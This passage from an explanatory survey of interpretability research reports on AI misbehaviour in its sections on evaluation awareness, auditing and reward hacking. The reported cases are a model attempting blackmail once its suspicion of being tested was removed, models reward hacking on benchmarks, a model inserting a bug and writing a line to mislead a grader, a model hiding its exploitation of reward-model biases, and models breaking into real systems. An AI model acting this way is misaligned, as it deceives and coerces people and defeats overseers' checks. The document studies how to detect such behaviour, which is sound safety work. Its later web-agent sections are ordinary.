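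Researchers can test a readout of a model's internal features by comparing it with what the model does next, as in a 2025 study of planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Before the model started the second line, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active, and it ended the line with that word.

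Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the vector had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan matters most in a different layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers knew the right layer, replacement consistently produced "mouse".

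The J-lens gave a stronger result. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The adjective changed even though the model wrote it before the rhyme, so the planned word must have influenced the words leading up to it. This is causal evidence about how the model uses a plan, but it doesn't explain how the model finds a suitable rhyme.

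### Suspecting a test

One of Anthropic's safety evaluations tests whether the model will resort to blackmail. The model gets access to a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 as it processed the emails, before it had written anything. The lens's output included "leverage" at the messages about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. So the model represented both the opportunity for blackmail and the suspicion that the situation wasn't real.

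To find out whether the suspicion mattered, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 word tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

| | Unchanged | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is more specific than the steering experiment that Google DeepMind cited, because the researchers could list the words they had removed. Suspicion of a test was one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, since the altered model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. The main comparison was with the unchanged model, so removing the same number of unrelated words would be a useful check that general damage didn't cause the blackmail.

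In Sonnet 4.5, much of the suspicion was also visible in the written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in Opus 4.6 where it wasn't. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an NLA description for each token, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to one. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

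The 5% threshold is fairly weak because the researchers estimated the background rate from only 50 ordinary coding sessions, of which the NLA measure flagged 2. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, though, so the measure wasn't just flagging sessions at random.

Better evidence comes from changing how much a prompt looks like a test. The researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a compound into a request from someone who had just made it in the lab. The model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the measure as expected.

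The NLA measure did worst on the blackmail test, where it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. This was partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. Their study detected unverbalised awareness in Opus 4.6 but, unlike the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, didn't show that the awareness caused good behaviour.

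### Explaining an action after the fact

An investigator usually starts with a strange transcript and no hypothesis, and an NLA can help because it doesn't require a question in advance. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne.

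This led them to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from small clues. Retraining without the faulty examples would confirm the cause, but developers already have something specific to fix.

Another case shows why it helps to combine methods. A user asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool to calculate a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which could look like deception.

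According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers interpreted this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to mislead. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer early. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they later outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result.

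In a similar case, the J-lens listed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" just after the wrong result. The system prompt had described the tool calls as private, which probably accounts for "hiding", so these words alone don't show that the model had planned a deception from the start. The attribution graph is the best evidence of a mechanism here, but it explains only why the model answered 491, not why it did not mention the tool's error.

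Other audit findings only detect internal states. Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to insert one. The J-lens listed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. In training, an early version of Claude Mythos used a macro in a program although the instructions ruled out macros, and included the line "No_macro_used=True". An NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's written reasoning never mentioned. Both readings fit the actions well, but they don't show that the model would have behaved differently without those states.

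Real incidents are harder to investigate because there are so many transcripts to search. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 481 million transcripts. Using an NLA to read just 50 positions in each would generate about 12 trillion tokens, so an investigator would first need to select the transcripts worth reading with a method that uses less compute.

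The test instructions had described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Whether a model took a system to be real is partly about its internal state, so its activations could provide evidence. The instructions had already introduced the idea of a simulation, so finding "simulation" in a J-lens reading wouldn't be enough. Researchers could learn more by comparing readings from before and after the model saw signs of a real company, and then testing whether suppressing "simulation" made it stop.

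### Internal signals of cheating

Researchers at Goodfire looked for a signal that takes little enough compute to monitor every run. They gave three strong open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, tasks from three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

The researchers use the term broadly. Their examples include copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently, as well as recognising an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests. Reasoning about hidden tests and then solving the problem properly is much less serious than stealing the answers, so the rates shouldn't be read as rates of sabotage or theft.

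Goodfire computed the signal as the difference in average activations between contrasting sets of simple synthetic code examples. It then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another described an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible pattern. Neither passage resembles the original code, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in a fairly general sense.

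Probes for this signal caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data. They are also fast enough to use during a run, so a developer could pause a run that looks suspicious. A developer could also look for tasks that can't be completed honestly and remove those tasks before further training.

The high rate of cheating makes accuracy a poor measure of such a probe. If 96% of runs involve reward hacking, a detector that flags everything is right 96% of the time. The share of honest runs it flags is more useful, but 100 runs would include only four honest ones. Researchers need a separate set of honest runs, preferably including some in which the model discusses cheating and decides against it.

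Goodfire found that a signal related to cheating accompanies reward hacking, which its title describes as models "knowing" what they are doing. This finding suggests the signal can help detect cheating, but doesn't establish that it helps cause it. To test that, researchers could remove the signal's direction during a run and measure whether the model cheats less. Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment with a model's suspicion that it was being tested.

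Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine four versions of a model that other researchers had taught to cheat on coding tasks. Those researchers first trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it for cheating through reinforcement learning. On ordinary requests for code, with no test to cheat on, the lens's readout at the start of the reply included words such as "fake" and "secretly". These words were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning. The lens had detected an effect of the training, but if used to detect cheating on a particular task, it would have flagged harmless requests.

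Both Anthropic methods also found traces of a hidden goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version was trained on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The J-lens listed "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. It listed neither word for a normal version of the model, and the older logit lens did not find them in the altered version.

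Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit the same kind of model. With an NLA, the agent could work out that the odd habits came from knowledge of reward-model biases, even without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on that model's knowledge of the fictional study as well as on the activations. An agent that could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents, also did well by looking up "reward model", and adding the NLA didn't improve its results.

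Among these studies, an experiment that builds on the J-lens comes closest to explaining how training changes honesty. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real).

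Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-lens readings taken before the model wrote its report. When the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the score rose again to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. On a second test, whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement. Some of that reversal may have been a general effect, because the original model also became more deceptive.

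## Web agents that invent page elements

An agent that browses the web can fail by trying to use a page element that doesn't exist, such as a search box on a page without one. Researchers found most of the circuits in the earlier sections using prompts of a sentence or two that they wrote themselves. A web agent's prompt describes a whole page and changes after every click, so explaining an error on a live website is a hard test for the same methods.

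van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the code that builds each prompt, runs the model's actions and returns the results.

### Looking for a Tesla on CarMax

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then an action from the list. Each action had a type, such as CLICK or TYPE, and a selector, the text that identifies the page element. An instruction in capital letters prohibited any action outside the list.

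The model took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes of up to ten steps, and 32.6% of those actions named an element that was not available. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car retailer. The model tried to type into a search box, but the list of available actions did not include that. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page to browse the cars.

Invented elements were often called "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The logit lens showed similar words from about layer 21 of 28. At layer 24 the top word was often the Chinese for "search", which the English word later replaced. So the model seems to represent the action to take in general terms and then name an element that would suit it. This describes the error well but doesn't explain why the list fails to correct it.

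A harness can catch every action that uses an invented element by checking it against the list of elements on the page, then ask the model to try again. Developers therefore don't need to understand the circuit behind this error to stop a web agent from using an invented search box. But a model with an unsuitable plan might still choose the wrong element from the list, and other agents make errors that checking a list can't catch.

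### Predicting the error and steering away from it

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the model would hallucinate an action, and tested them on separate episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 at layer 18.

They then turned the probes into steering vectors:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

Here w contains the probe's weights and σ the standard deviation of each activation in the training data. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. They multiplied v by a strength between 10 and 80 and added it to the residual stream. Each cell below gives the percentage of errors fixed, then the percentage of valid actions broken.

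| Position and layer | Strength 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 14.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 0 / 100 |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 43.9 / 0 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 48.8 / 30.2 | 0 / 96.9 |
| Start of the selector's value, layer 18 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 46.3 / 10.1 | 46.3 / 19.4 | 12.2 / 57.4 | 0 / 100 |

The best setting fixed 85% of errors and broke 7% of valid actions. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would reduce the share of invented elements from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and about half of the remaining errors would be new ones. That is a large improvement, but judging from the percentages, the test probably included only about 41 errors, and 85% was the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. An error also counted as fixed whenever the new action was on the list,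 so clicking "Careers" would count as a success on the CarMax task.

The vector's effect depended on the format of the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues kept the same tasks but replaced the JSON list of actions with a numbered list and told the model to answer in the new style. The same vector fixed 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid actions. The size of the drop is uncertain because both tests had so few errors. But the vector probably contains information about the layout of a JSON action, since a direction that represented only "this element doesn't exist" should work equally well in both formats.

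These results show that changing one vector, just before the model writes the selector, can determine whether it names a listed element. They don't show which components normally produce that difference, or what on the page causes it. A useful further test would be to steer valid actions in the opposite direction. If the model then invented plausible elements such as "Search make, model, or keyword", the direction would probably be part of the natural failure. If it wrote nonsense, the vector might just be a way to push the model back to the list.

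### Which components are responsible?

Circuit methods usually assume localisability, meaning that a few components and input positions are responsible for a behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues looked for such components by multiplying the output of each MLP layer by ten and by adding noise to each attention head, one at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Some made valid actions invalid, but the resulting errors didn't resemble the natural ones. For example, amplifying the MLP in layer 15 turned one selector into "VA R-" followed by a long row of zeros.

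Earlier work on other hallucinations had found that MLP layers can overwhelm the information that attention heads copy from the prompt. The researchers therefore strengthened groups of heads and weakened groups of MLPs. In the best of more than 40 combinations, they tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. This fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Because valid actions are twice as common as errors, the overall error rate would fall by only about 1.3 percentage points. Also strengthening the heads in layer 27 broke 27.6% of valid actions.

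Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed over many components. That is plausible, but testing heads one at a time can miss a small circuit with backups, as it nearly did with "Mary" and "John". Unlike the researchers who studied abstention, Aghzal and colleagues didn't learn gates for many components at once, so a better search might still find a smaller circuit.

The researchers also had trouble finding which part of the input was responsible. They took cases where the model had written "Search" and added noise to different parts of the prompt. With noise in the task description, the probability of "Search" was still 0.67, but with noise in the action list it fell to 0.33. The invention therefore depends on the list in some way, although noise over such a long stretch of text could disturb almost any prediction.

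Restoring one clean vector in the last layer brought back 0.36 of the lost probability. This is weak evidence of where the error arises, because the last layer's vector almost determines the next token by itself. Restoring the output of any single attention layer brought back at most 0.075, and any single MLP at most 0.067.

For valid actions, the model could also get the selector from either the action list or its own history. In about half of these actions, it had already used the same selector in an earlier step. Noise in the action list then made little difference, because the model could copy the selector from its history. A circuit averaged over all valid actions would mix this copying with selection from the list.

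Aghzal and colleagues also tried an SAE with 131,072 features that other researchers had trained on this model. The ten features that differed most between valid and hallucinated actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on ordinary text lacks features for what an agent does. But they applied the SAE to layer 27, the last layer, because restoring activations there had the largest effect. Their best steering vectors came from layers 17 and 18, and features for the error might have been easier to find in those layers.

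### Two runs that differ in only one way

Activation patching needs matched runs, like the two prompts about keys on a cabinet. Aghzal and colleagues use the term stationarity for the related assumption that inputs stay comparable from one step to the next. On a live website, a valid action and an invented one usually come from different pages with different histories.

The researchers tried to create matched pairs by taking first steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removing that action from the list and running the model again. The model invented an element in only 38% of cases, and otherwise chose something else from the list. The two runs also soon led to different pages. At the next step, the model chose the same selector in both runs only 28% of the time, and the word overlap between the pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

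This is strong evidence against using patching to compare whole episodes. It matters less for explaining a single step, because the 38% are nearly matched pairs in which one missing list entry turns a valid action into an invented one. Researchers could replace the entry with another of the same length, to keep token positions aligned, and patch between the two prompts before the runs diverge. These pairs might not be typical of all invented elements, but they would be a reasonable place to start.

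Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) made matched pairs for a simpler agent decision in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, which studies why a model calls a tool or answers directly. They changed only the verb of a coding request in prompts of several hundred tokens. Qwen3-8B began its response with the marker that opens a tool call when asked to "write" a function, and with ordinary text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept 500 pairs that showed this contrast.

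Patching the last position at layer 24 restored the tool call in every test pair. The average difference between the two kinds of prompt gave a vector that could switch tool calls on or off in every pair. To explain the difference, Gong and colleagues showed that the instructions for formatting a tool call made the model likely to call a tool, and that verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed this tendency. Disabling the five strongest of these features raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 25.5%.

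This is a fuller explanation than Aghzal and colleagues could give, because it includes some of what creates the vector. But when Gong and colleagues searched for a circuit, they also needed many distributed components to reproduce the behaviour closely. Steering can therefore have a strong effect on a behaviour that is hard to localise, even when the prompts are carefully matched, so a changing website isn't the only reason for this combination.

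### When does the model decide?

The result from probing the model at the end of the prompt challenges a third assumption, temporal locality, which is that a decision happens at a single moment. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the model is already set to make the error before it writes anything, perhaps because of earlier steps.

The steering results suggest a weaker conclusion. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of errors, about half as many as steering at the start of the selector. By the start of the selector, the model has written its thought and usually the type of action, so some of the decision may form during that text. The early probe might also detect a risky page instead of a decision. If a shopping site has no search box, for example, the model is more likely to invent one, even if it hasn't yet decided what to do.

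*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports similar early signals for whole episodes, though their timing depends on the model and task. Its probes for Qwen-2.5-7B predicted eventual failure in the crafting game TextCraft with an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

Such probes may partly detect that a task is difficult rather than that a particular run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests probes more strictly by keeping all runs of a task in the same data split and comparing the probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run. For invented page elements, the natural baseline would be a classifier given only the text of the prompt.

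In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why such a baseline matters. They could identify the tool a request needed from the model's activations, but a separate text model that saw only the request did about as well. Steering gave better evidence that the activations affect the choice, switching the call to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs across eight models.

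### Needless calls and broken repairs

Tool-use errors are a simpler way to study agents, and the results suggest how to improve on the web study. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, examined why models call tools when they should ask for missing information. They trained SAEs first on web text and then on tool-use data. Five or fewer features usually predicted the model's decision almost as well as the full activations did.

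This supports the idea that SAEs for agents need data from agents, although the decision was also simpler than choosing a page element. Shi and colleagues then fitted a formula for the probability of a tool call:

P(call) = σ(β × m + β₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and m is the average activity of the features for calling minus that of the features against it. If only the features mattered, β₀ would be zero and a tie would give a 50% chance of calling. In Qwen3.5-4B, the chance at a tie was 89%. All six models were more likely than not to call at a tie, though what counts as a tie depends on how the researchers scale and select the features.

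Correcting for this bias in Qwen3.5-9B raised accuracy from 37.6% to 54.6% on requests that needed no call, but lowered it from 96.5% to 91.7% on requests that needed one. The same correction made Gemma 3 1B worse overall and hardly changed Gemma 3 4B.

A net improvement can hide many new errors. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered Phi-3.5-mini among four options: calling a tool, asking for information, answering directly and declining. The steering corrected 107 decisions and broke 52, a net gain of 55. But only 93 of the decisions it affected were right to begin with, so it broke more than half of those. Another 46 errors turned into different errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the intended steering vector, and in Mistral 7B random vectors did better on average.

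Aghzal and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, which would be easy to add to their steering test. They also steered every action, whereas Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, steered only when a probe predicted an error. Across six models, needless tool calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Random sets of neurons predicted the errors almost as well as the selected ones, so successful prediction again revealed little about what caused them.

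Simple checks can also compete with probes. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the last layer to detect wrong tool calls with 73% to 86% accuracy. Running the agent three times and comparing its calls was about 94% accurate, but it took more computation and missed more than half of the errors in one of the three models.

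### What one small model can show

Testing a single model is enough to show that standard methods can fail to localise an agent's error, but not how often they fail or whether larger models invent elements for the same reason. According to Aghzal and colleagues, earlier tests found that even frontier models named nonexistent elements when limited to basic actions such as clicking and typing. But a larger model might copy from a list much more reliably, so its remaining errors could have other causes. The researchers expect similar difficulties with robots, coding agents and tool use, but they base this on studies of behaviour, not on new analysis of those models' internals.

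The tool-call vector gives some reason to expect findings to carry over between models. Gong and colleagues found the same general arrangement in seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, though in different layers. The effect was much weaker in Granite 3.3 8B, where removing the vector stopped only 35.5% of tool calls on requests without an explicit instruction, compared with at least 93% in the others.

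Longer contexts also reduced the effect. In conversations of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens with 16 to 43 tools, removing the vector from Qwen3-8B stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns that had none. Wu and colleagues likewise switched only 31% to 43% of calls in stored multi-turn conversations.

Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks in which researchers know what triggered an agent's failure. Saved copies of websites would make such benchmarks easier to build. Researchers could remove the search box from a copy of a page, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether a method identifies the missing box as the reason the model invents one.
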